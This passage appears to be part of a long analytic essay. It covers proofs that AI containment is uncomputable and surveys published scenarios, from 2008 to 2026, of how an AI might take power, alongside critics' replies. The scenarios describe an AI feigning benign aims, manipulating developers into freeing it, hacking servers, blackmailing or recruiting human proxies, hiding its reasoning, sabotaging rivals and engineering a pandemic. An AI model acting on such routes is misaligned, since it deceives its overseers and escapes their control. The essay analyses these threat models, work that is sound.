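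His reasoning, in short, starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. You could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". Given its own text, the contrary program would halt if and only if it doesn't halt, which is impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

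Alfonseca and colleagues carry this over to harm:

1. Assume there is a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people.
2. Take any computation *T* and any input *I*. *T* is isolated from the world, so it can't hurt anyone while it runs.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions. The first is to run *T* on *I*. The second is to do something that definitely harms people and takes a finite time.
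4. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm goes on to the second instruction and people come to harm. If *T* runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets there and nobody is hurt.
5. Apply the assumed procedure to HaltHarm. It reports harm exactly when *T* finishes:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

6. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so the procedure doesn't exist.

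They define containing a machine as stopping it when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise letting it act. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program an ordinary computer can, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. A perfect container would then need the procedure from step 1.

They also draw on Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result. For any property of what a program does, if some programs have it and others lack it, no general method can determine whether a given program has it. They argue that being superintelligent is one such property, so there is no general way to tell from a program whether a superintelligence has arrived.

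### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about *every* program, but individual programs can still be judged. A program that adds two and two and then stops is clearly harmless, and much harder cases may also be settled one at a time. The busy beaver, which the paper uses as an illustration, is an example. A busy beaver is a tiny program that, among all those of its size that eventually stop, writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues were writing, the best known five-state program ran for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and it was still unknown whether about 40 others of that size ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the best known program was the five-state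 busy beaver.

Operators can also refuse to run any program without a proof that it is safe. Their checker reports either "proved safe" or "don't know", and they treat "don't know" as a no. Turing's result doesn't rule out such a checker. For example, one that always reports "don't know" is trivial to write and perfectly safe, because the operators would never run anything. The theorem applies to the paper's definition of containment because that definition requires the container to let every harmless program run. Without that requirement containment is possible, but, much as with the narrow channel, the operators give up usefulness for safety, since they will turn away many harmless programs, perhaps including all the useful ones.

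None of the six steps depends on intelligence. HaltHarm could be a stupid program, and the theorem covers calendar apps as much as superintelligences. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none of them will start a nuclear war. They say it isn't obvious that the same confidence would carry over to superintelligence. That is fair because the AI, unlike a calendar app, is assumed to be searching for a way round its safeguards, although the proof doesn't use that assumption.

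Another objection concerns step 3, where the program can carry out the harmful action directly. Physical containment is meant to prevent this. If operators seal a machine in a room with no output, they don't need to predict what its program will do, so it doesn't matter that they can't. If they add a text terminal, the machine can do harm only through what a reader does next, which depends on the reader as well as the program. The operators would then need to predict people, which is hard for reasons that have little to do with computability.

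A more technical objection is that real computers have finite memory, while Turing's machines have an unlimited tape. On a finite computer, you can settle whether a program halts by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. The objection is correct but doesn't help in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible states.

The title, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, is much stronger than the theorem. The paper proves that no container can be both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive. A careful operator could accept that limit if enough useful programs could be proved safe.

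### Proofs about ordinary code

Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that they would. They wrote that formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs, worked only for highly restricted programs and inputs, in safety-critical uses such as train scheduling. Ten years after they posted the paper, the restrictions are much looser. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

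Programmers often test a library by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs through a small test program to see whether anything breaks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for all the specified inputs under 64 megabytes. That is far more inputs than any test could try. However, the proofs hold only within a mathematical model of one kind of processor and of the Linux operating system, so a mistake in the model could undermine them.

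For this reason, Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that someone has proved. A person still has to check the statement of what to prove, the model of the machine and the program that checks the proof. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents in a Google DeepMind project had proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

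The most direct use of such proofs for containment would be on the box itself. Babcock and colleagues had found serious flaws in every major product they looked at. Proofs could in time remove many of these flaws, which would make it harder for an AI to break out by mechanical means.

They also partly avoid the trade-off between use and safety. A program checks the 6.5 million lines about Signal and reports whether they prove the statement that people approved, so nobody has to read them. People receive one bit that reflects a lot of work by the AI. They don't have to trust the AI either, which partly solves I. J. Good's problem of taking advice from a machine that may not be docile. An AI might exploit a bug in the checker, and Keles notes that people now discuss new proofs with this risk in mind.

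But the method only answers questions that someone can write down as mathematics, and "will this advice hurt anyone?" isn't one of them. The software that runs a language model is ordinary code, so somebody could prove that it never crashes. But what the model writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and the same proof could hold whether the model's aims were good or terrible. To prove that its advice is harmless, you would need an exact definition of harm and a mathematical model of everyone who might act on the advice, instead of a model of a processor. Keles finds that correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Advice is closer to users than an interface is, so its correctness should be even harder to define.

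## Accounts of how an AI could take power (2008 to 2026)

An AI that has escaped its box, or was never in one, is still a program running on somebody else's computer. People generate its electricity and can cut it off. Any account of takeover therefore has to explain how the AI could gain so much control of the physical world that people can't stop it. Writers have explained this in different ways since 2008, and it helps to ask which steps in each account rely on machines and which rely on people.

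The accounts also differ in what people end up losing. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes three kinds of loss. Domination means that someone has illegitimate power to get you to do things you otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they agreed to it and it serves their interests. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, with things like food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. If AIs decided the planet's future, people with pleasant houses and plenty of friends would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

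Bales also warns against assuming that people lose whatever power an AI gains. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential, and the patients gain too. So an account of takeover has to show both how an AI would become powerful and why people would have less power as a result.

### A week, starting from an internet connection

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted the earliest of these accounts for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection published in 2008. He answered the objection that intelligence is no match for guns or money by pointing out that intelligence produced both. He also objected to picturing a superintelligence as a professor who is brilliant at chess but hopeless with people. Social skills depend on the brain too, he argued, so he saw no reason to exclude persuasion from a superintelligence's abilities. That seems right, though it doesn't follow that an AI would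 become superhuman at mathematics and persuasion at the same time.

Yudkowsky's scenario, which *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014) quotes, starts with an AI that can send email and has worked out how to design proteins for particular jobs. It orders molecules from commercial laboratories and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get at least one person to combine them. The result is crude microscopic machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery until it has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week. At the speed of Vinge's prisoner, the AI would have some 19,000 years to think during that week, mostly while it waited for deliveries.

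The laboratory staff and the couriers are doing their normal jobs, so only one person in the plan has to do anything odd. Once the nanotechnology works, the AI no longer needs anyone. Yudkowsky thought it wouldn't bother with robot armies or blackmail after that, and that an AI with no particular regard for people would use their atoms for something else. In this story the AI kills people but hardly dominates them, because it has no use for their obedience.

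A lot depends on the protein step. In late 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 became able to predict the shapes of most proteins, but molecular nanotechnology didn't follow. Predicting a shape is much easier than designing a working machine, so this mainly shows that the step was harder than it sounded.

MIRI, which had posted the request on the forum LessWrong, wanted routes that relied less on nanotechnology and would be plausible with technology that normal scientists expected within 15 years. Some readers were unimpressed. One mockingly proposed writing stories set in the past instead, such as one in which an AI in 1920 does arithmetic over the phone, outcompetes every human calculator and takes over the world. Everyone can now do that arithmetic with a spreadsheet, and ordinary software may likewise be able to design such molecules by the time an AI can. This is a good objection unless one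 AI gains the ability well before everybody else has it, which Yudkowsky thought likely.

### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that also described four ways of limiting an AI's capabilities, gives a more general account. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), an online reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

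- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for escaping control, winning support and steering what people do
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and also for escaping control
- technology research, for weapons, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

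Escape appears under both manipulation and hacking, so the AI could get out through people or through machines.

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI that could outwit any single hacker wouldn't qualify. An AI with all six superpowers would win more or less by definition, and the hard part is explaining how it gets them. Bostrom argues that an AI could use one skill to gain others. For example, an AI that is good enough at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks.

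He divides the takeover into four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that increasingly helps to improve itself. In the second phase, the AI does most of the improving and perhaps acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. It then prepares covertly, making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

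*Nick Bostrom* (2018), an article on the blog A Medley of Potpourri, describes the covert phase in more detail. The AI pretends to have modest abilities and manipulates people into making changes that they think will improve it but that set it free, much like the helpful advice in Vinge's account. It then recruits people online as "paid dupes" and secretly hacks computer systems, including automated laboratories. These laboratories are an important change from Yudkowsky's version because they could do the work of the one person who had to put the deliveries together.

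According to the same article, Bostrom stresses that a superintelligence wouldn't make a plan so stupid that people could spot its weaknesses. That is plausible for the third phase, when the AI may already have all six superpowers. But an AI that formed its own aims earlier would have to hide them while it was still fairly weak. There could be a stage when the AI is clever enough to want to hide its aims but not clever enough to succeed, which would give its developers a warning. How long that stage lasts depends on how fast the second phase goes.

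### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky doesn't think the danger depends on superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AIs can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies. His figures, which he adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, are 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train the AI and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run it:

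$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}.$$

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These figures are rough, but the argument still holds if they are off by a fairly large amount. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would still be 30 million, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

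Having many copies helps an AI take power only if the copies cooperate. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that they do, and that they want to overthrow humanity. Copies of a single AI might well share its aims, and he notes that they could coordinate by email. It's less obvious that AIs from rival companies would cooperate. He thinks a balance of power between companies and governments won't protect people if the AIs on every side are willing to work together against them. Bales considers the opposite case, in which several powerful AIs compete and people side with some against others. So a lot depends on whether AIs can make deals more easily with each other or with people.

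In Karnofsky's main scenario, people put AIs to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, and the AIs mostly behave while they wait for an opportunity. A few get caught stealing or lying, but nobody stops using AI because of it. People could still attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are, so the AIs need property of their own, which he calls an "AI headquarters".

One way for the AIs to get a safe place to operate is through human allies, whom they win over by deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities have little reason to look. Another way is to exploit security holes in a company's own servers and make their activity look like normal work. The AIs build most of their factories, robots and weapons after they have a safe place. The order could be different if armies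 had already put AIs in charge of drones, because they might be able to defend some territory from the start.

He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes that world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", since anyone with enough computers could create a huge number of AIs. A single AI might hack into enough servers to run a few copies of itself. It might also recruit a few people and use its earnings to rent more computers, in an operation that could look like a finance firm from the outside.

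Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison makes the threat easy to take seriously, but it also shows how much they would depend on people on Earth for tasks such as signing leases and carrying boxes. He uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which covers all three of Bales's losses.

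### The Sable story

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a long fictional account of an AI takeover. SuperSummary's guide to the book describes the AI, Sable, as an advanced reasoning model that a company called Galvanic has just finished training. AI in Context's comparison of the book with a video version adds that Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, which presumably makes its plans much harder for Galvanic to read.

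Sable is weaker than the AI in Yudkowsky's earlier chapter. According to Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, Sable can't yet redesign itself without risking its goals, so it must gain power in other ways. It infiltrates Galvanic and replaces the company's smaller public model with one of its own design, which gives it influence over millions of users. It gathers money and helpers through scams, remote jobs, bribery, lobbying and criminal networks. It also sabotages rival AI projects and pushes for more robots and automated laboratories so it can do physical work.

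A virus that Sable has designed then escapes from a laboratory through a mixture of manipulation and human error, causing a pandemic. The virus seems mild at first but causes cancer, and people turn to the AI for cures, according to The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* So people are still doing things for Sable at this stage, because they want to live. In the book's next chapter, Sable becomes superintelligent, which leads to humanity's extinction.

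This story is much slower and more crowded than the one Yudkowsky told in 2008, but he hasn't necessarily become more cautious. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, says that he and Soares chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The book also says that events probably wouldn't go this way, because the smartest entity around would have many options. Finding a hole in the plot therefore doesn't refute the book, nor would the lack of one be much evidence for it.

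### Power that people hand over

People might give an AI power voluntarily. One reader who answered MIRI's request in 2014 imagined an AI that gives free advice to anyone who asks. Organisations that follow the advice do much better than those that don't, so before long the AI is more or less running the world. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from a series whose authors speak only for themselves, argues at greater length for a similar outcome. It predicts that people "will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically" and will miss any chance to take them back.

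In 2016 Google used an AI to manage its servers' energy use and cut the energy needed to cool them by 40 per cent. Developers also connected their AIs to the open internet, which many safety researchers had assumed nobody would do. The argument is that if companies always connect the most capable AI to whatever it can improve, the first AI that could threaten everyone will probably already be running much of the economy.

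Competition then weakens the checks. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good AIs. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI's recommendations without review. If the AI really is better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn far more. But a firm could also check only the large or strange trades and lose much less speed. Some rules also bind every competitor. Airlines, for example, mostly don't compete by skipping safety inspections, because regulators would ground them.

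By the time people want to remove the AI, removing it may cause serious harm. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with the AI and only 100 without it, removing the AI would let 100 more die each week. A worldwide shutdown would also need broad agreement. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. People objected so strongly that President Hoover instead asked them to dim their lights for one minute.

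The essay concedes that a tribute motivates people less than an emergency, and people have accepted expensive shutdowns in emergencies. On 11 September 2001, American authorities cleared the sky of civilian aircraft within a few hours. But everybody had seen the attack, and one agency could order the shutdown. If an AI had never done anything visibly hostile, people would have no such reason to switch it off, and no agency could order the whole world to do so.

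In this account, people are disenfranchised before anyone dominates them. Bales was writing about AIs that actively seize power, and he set this kind of drift aside. But drift can still lead to a seizure of power, because an AI that already ran the infrastructure could turn it to its own purposes, or use it to build power supplies and supply chains that no person oversees.

### Working through a leader

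The blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* came out of an argument between its author and a friend. The friend thought the market for power is mostly efficient, meaning roughly that so many people already compete for power that few easy gains are left. He added that societies, unlike computers, notice when something strange is happening and push back. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over whole countries with merely human abilities, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same through one or more human proxies.

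The author then answers three objections. The first is that dictators never had complete control, because other people constrained them. The author replies that they had enough control to build whatever their armies needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, and that an AI would need only enough to build the infrastructure that lets it do without people. The second objection is that the dictators may just have been lucky. The author accepts that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, but argues that an AI can also wait or help to destabilise a society, and that it can back many candidates and drop those who get nowhere. The third is that proxies might be hard to find, since religions struggle to convert adults and have grown mostly through births and conquest. The author replies that existing chatbots have already led some users to act against their own interests.

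The portfolio idea is stronger than it may sound. If each proxy has one chance in 1,000 of taking over a country, and their chances are independent, then 1,000 proxies give the AI about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The trouble is that each of them can also talk. If each has a 1 per cent chance of going to the police or a newspaper, the chance that all 1,000 keep quiet is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

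One confession needn't expose the other proxies if they don't know about each other, but it would tell people what to look for.

It's also unclear how the AI would control a proxy who had won. The post suggests that modern surveillance will help future dictators deal with disloyal subordinates. The AI would have the same problem with the dictator, who would command the police and the power stations and might not want an adviser who knows everything. The AI would be much safer if it ran the surveillance itself.

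The first targets might be the heads of AI companies. The post suggests that they already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards what they helped make. Their companies' models also write code that runs almost everywhere, so persuading one of them could give the AI extensive access to machines. The author doesn't expect takeover to happen through proxies, because there are probably quicker ways, but uses the argument to show how little persuasive ability might be enough.

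One commenter asked what an AI would do with this power if it still couldn't run civilisation without humans. Another answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots, and then take over. Until then, people living under the proxy would be dominated, though humanity would not be strictly disenfranchised, since a person would still be giving the orders. Bales says that much the same issues arise in a similar case, where AIs steer civilisation by shaping what people want and believe.

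### Which steps need people

| Account | Steps that rely on people | Steps that rely on machines | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Laboratories fill orders and one helper assembles the results | Nanotechnology builds better nanotechnology | Their lives, with little domination first |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Developers modify the AI, and paid dupes help it | Hacking during the covert phase, new technology for the open one | All influence, and perhaps their lives |
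| Karnofsky, 2022 | Allies rent servers and buy property | Hacking and faked activity early, robots and weapons later | Any or all of Bales's three |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Users, employers, officials and criminals supply money and access | Infiltration of Galvanic early, robots and automated laboratories later | Their lives |
| *Takeover Not Required* | People install the AI and can't agree to remove it | Infrastructure that people have connected, then independent supplies | Influence first, possibly everything later |
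| *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* | Proxies take power and order building work | Surveillance, then infrastructure that runs without people | Freedom from domination, then influence |

In nearly every account, the AI uses people early, to gain money, access and time. Hacking also comes early in three of the six accounts, sometimes before the AI has recruited anyone. Physical machinery that can keep the AI going without human help comes late. *Takeover Not Required* is a partial exception, since people connect the AI to physical systems near the beginning, but the AI still gets its own power supply last.

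The reason for this order is that people run the power stations and chip factories, so an AI that attacked people before it had replacements for them would cut off its own electricity. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is strong enough to control people but not so strong that it no longer needs their labour or permission. He isn't sure that the zone exists. In Yudkowsky's chapter the AI passes through the zone in about a week, whereas a proxy could easily take decades to win power in a country.

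An AI in the zone might also prefer trade to force. If it attacks, people may try to shut it down, with help from any other AIs they control. If it pays for labour and buildings like any other customer, it avoids that risk, and someone who rents it a warehouse at a fair price hasn't yet lost anything. Peace would be most secure while people still had something the AI wanted to buy.

The shared last step also weakens the claim that a clever AI would have many routes to power. If an AI can't build a self-sufficient industry quickly, or can't do it without anyone noticing, most of these plans stall at that step. The most plausible accounts would be those in which people build that industry for the AI, because they want it or because their government orders them to.

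## The case that intelligence is not enough (2015 to 2025)

Most critics of these takeover accounts accept that a machine could one day think much better than people, but they doubt that this would give it much power.

### A brain without hands

Elephants have much bigger brains than mice, but they don't rule them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked what would follow if a superintelligence stood in the same relation to us. He raised the question in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book that a journal published in 2015. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a huge gain in power. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had given no animal a comparable gain. Extra intelligence may therefore add a great deal of power at one point on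 the scale and very little elsewhere.

In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI replied that the gap between an AI and a person could be far wider than the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since computer hardware can run perhaps a million times faster than a brain. Davis had said that running faster only saves time, and MIRI answered that saving time is what makes the machine dangerous. It compared the AI to someone who goes back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who could conceivably dominate the period. But this traveller brings the technology along, and someone who arrived with only a quick mind would first have to spend weeks finding food.

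The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar objection in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk. He imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could have spent his whole career studying feline motivation and still failed to persuade the cat. Cegłowski thought an AI would start out in the same position, "sitting on a server somewhere" and having to talk to people to get what it wanted. If it was clever enough, it might understand people no better than we understand cats. He thought a body might not help much either, because even Einstein, a burly man, would have had to use brute force, and the cat could do pretty well in that fight.

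In practice, Hawking could have had the cat in its carrier within minutes by asking someone else to do it. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (MIRI, 2017) pointed out that an AI could hire somebody through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. An AI could also trade shares, rent computers or make phone calls without a body. Powerful people rarely use much of their own strength, and even a frail president can send an army into action by signing an order.

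MIRI also argued that people are easier to persuade than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. That is true, but it doesn't show that people are easy to persuade. Plenty of people would put a stranger's cat in a carrier for $20 because the job is obviously harmless, but that is little evidence of what they would do if the job looked dangerous. An AI that relied on hired help would do best to split its plan into jobs that each look about as harmless as moving a cat, like those of the laboratories and couriers in Yudkowsky's scenario.

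Cegłowski's other animal example is the emu. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns to protect farmers' crops, but the birds scattered and the army gave up. MIRI replied that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emus didn't win for long either. The government also paid a bounty for dead emus, and people claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Paying many people with ordinary guns worked much better than sending soldiers, which counts against an argument that a clever AI couldn't get things done by hiring people.

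Some of what Cegłowski took for granted in 2016 is no longer true. Developers have since given AI agents browsers, email accounts and the ability to run code, so an AI on a server no longer lacks agency in the way he meant. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a better grasp of people than people have of cats. He thought AI was progressing by pouring data into simple networks, which left nothing for a machine to improve in itself, but AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them. He is still right that an AI needs people for most physical work, such as repairs. He also complained that "we can't even build a secure webcam". He meant that nobody could build a safe superintelligence, but the same poor workmanship would also weaken any system built to contain one.

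In 2014, Davis suggested that conventional programs whose behaviour people understand very well should control the power grid and nuclear weapons, and that every robot should contain an off switch it can't reach, perhaps with a small grenade attached. Both suggestions are still sensible, but an AI that is good at hacking could take over the conventional program that runs a power station. A grenade inside a robot also wouldn't affect a copy of its software on a computer in another country.

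### Waiting for results

Even if the AI gets all the help it wants, it may not know how to do what it is planning. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem just by thinking about it. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears one day in 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

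Kelly's reason is that experiments take calendar time. No one can work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because the necessary measurements aren't in it. Somebody has to make them, and that can go no faster than the cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation doesn't avoid the wait, because someone has to check the results against the real system, which runs at its own speed.

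A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of work, and each round consists of a month's thinking and a month's experiment. People would take

$$20 \times (1 + 1) = 40\ \text{months}.$$

An AI that thinks a million times faster spends almost no time thinking but still takes 20 months. It can finish much sooner only if it needs fewer rounds, so an AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only five would finish in five months. Kelly allowed for some of this, since he expected an AI to speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask. His objection therefore applies most strongly to AIs whose main advantage is speed, like the prisoner in Vinge's comparison.

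MIRI conceded part of the point in its reply to Davis. If a discovery requires a massive particle accelerator, construction could limit progress more than thinking does, and people would then find it easier to monitor the AI. In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI suggested that an AI could get around the slowness of experience by collecting a lot of it at once. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 years has about 100,000 appointments. Britain's health service has that many in roughly 3.6 hours, so a program that learned from a year of its records would have the equivalent of 50,000 years in practice. This works well for effects that show up within the year, but 50,000 doctors who each watched a drug for one year would not see harm that it causes after ten years.

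Kelly quoted a version of the mail-order protein scenario 12 years before AlphaFold 2. That program's success supports both sides. It worked out in days protein structures that would have taken experimenters years, but it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. Thinkism works rather well where the data already exist or where a subject needs hardly any, as in mathematics.

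### One falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a mind can infer from very little data. Humanity receives a signal from another universe at one bit per second. After about five hours, people notice that the message roughly repeats itself from the 16,385th bit, and they guess that it is a picture. The story also claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would, by the third frame, have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis worth considering, though perhaps not the leading one.

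titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, answered in 2023 with a calculation. According to Newton, two apples attract each other. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force is

$$F = \frac{G m^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.7 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}.$$

In ten seconds this attraction would move each apple by a little over a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in the acceleration, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, roughly seven billion times as much force. No webcam could detect the attraction, however intelligent the AI analysing the footage. The footage would show two apples falling side by side with no visible pull between them, which looks like evidence *against* the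 idea that masses attract. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to suppose that something about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple was out of shot.

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, but he needed a ball of about 160 kg, a very delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that observations have to be fit for purpose, and that nobody makes this kind by accident. The post also shows the reader a photograph-like apple and some grass, and only later explains that both came from computer graphics projects whose code included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

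Some readers disagreed in the comments on titotal's post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* One argued that Newton's theory seems simpler than Einstein's only because of how people learn physics, so a superintelligence might think of Einstein's first. titotal replied that Newton's takes far fewer symbols to write down. They may partly have been arguing about different claims. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI *considers* relativity, while titotal was mainly disputing that it could have good reason to believe the theory.

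titotal admits that a real AI would be nowhere near as constrained as this one. A modern language model doesn't have to rediscover gravity from a webcam, because it has read the textbooks. The principle still applies to things that nobody has measured, and those include quite ordinary facts, such as which of two guards at a data centre is more likely to break the rules.

Slow experiments protect people less against persuasion than against new weapons, partly because persuasion can be tested quickly. An AI studying how a cell ages has to wait for the cell, but one that talks to a million people a day can find out by the evening which wording makes them more likely to agree to a request. It also doesn't need to discover anything new to rent a server in someone else's name. Kelly's argument seriously weakens the scenario in which an AI invents nanotechnology within a week, but does much less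 damage to Karnofsky's, in which a great many AIs use skills that people already have.

### What nobody can predict

Good data about today may not tell an AI much about next month. Scientists call a system chaotic if small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If it starts at $e_0$ and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $L$, the forecast lasts for

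$$T = 2 \log_2 \frac{L}{e_0}\ \text{days}.$$

Now let an AI measure the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely. It gains

$$2 \log_2 1000 \approx 20\ \text{days}.$$

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some abilities have a low ceiling because large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only slightly. Weather simulations are quite good for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess from historical averages. Instruments a thousand times better than ours would extend the forecast by 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add 20 more, so a millionfold improvement would gain less than six weeks. Quantum physics also prevents anyone from measuring the starting conditions perfectly, so better instruments eventually stop helping at all.

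Pinball is harder to predict. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to this objection, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the discs on the table. A player who knew where the ball was to within the width of an atom would mispredict its position by more than a centimetre after 12 bounces.

Human brains may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes evidence that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, with errors growing in less than a second. Even a perfect copy of any part of a brain that behaves this way would soon stop matching the original. That would spoil one way to manipulate a gatekeeper, in which the AI simulates them, tries thousands of sentences on the simulation, and uses the one that works. AI Impacts also mocks stories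 in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with nanofactories. Such a chain will include at least one step that nobody can predict.

But a plan doesn't have to depend on such predictions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that if you asked a helpful oracle for plans, its plans wouldn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. A hostile AI could presumably do the same. Pilots can land without predicting every gust of wind because they keep correcting their course, and an AI in a conversation can likewise adjust after every reply. It can also work with averages. If one person in a hundred will click on a link, an AI that writes to 10,000 people can expect about 100 clicks without knowing who will click.

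So chaos is a bigger problem for an AI that gets few chances to correct itself. An oracle that can send only a few short answers, and rarely learns their results, can't steer a long chain of events, whereas an agent with an email account can watch what happens and try again.

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman drew a more hopeful conclusion from the difficulty of prediction. As AI Impacts summarises their argument, extra skill matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible. Over longer periods, the best anyone can do is follow rules of thumb, so an AI would have less of an advantage. An AI running a company might do no better than a human chief executive with AI advisers for the short-term work. As evidence, Barak and Edelman cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of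 parliament and chief executives, whose jobs supposedly involve longer horizons.

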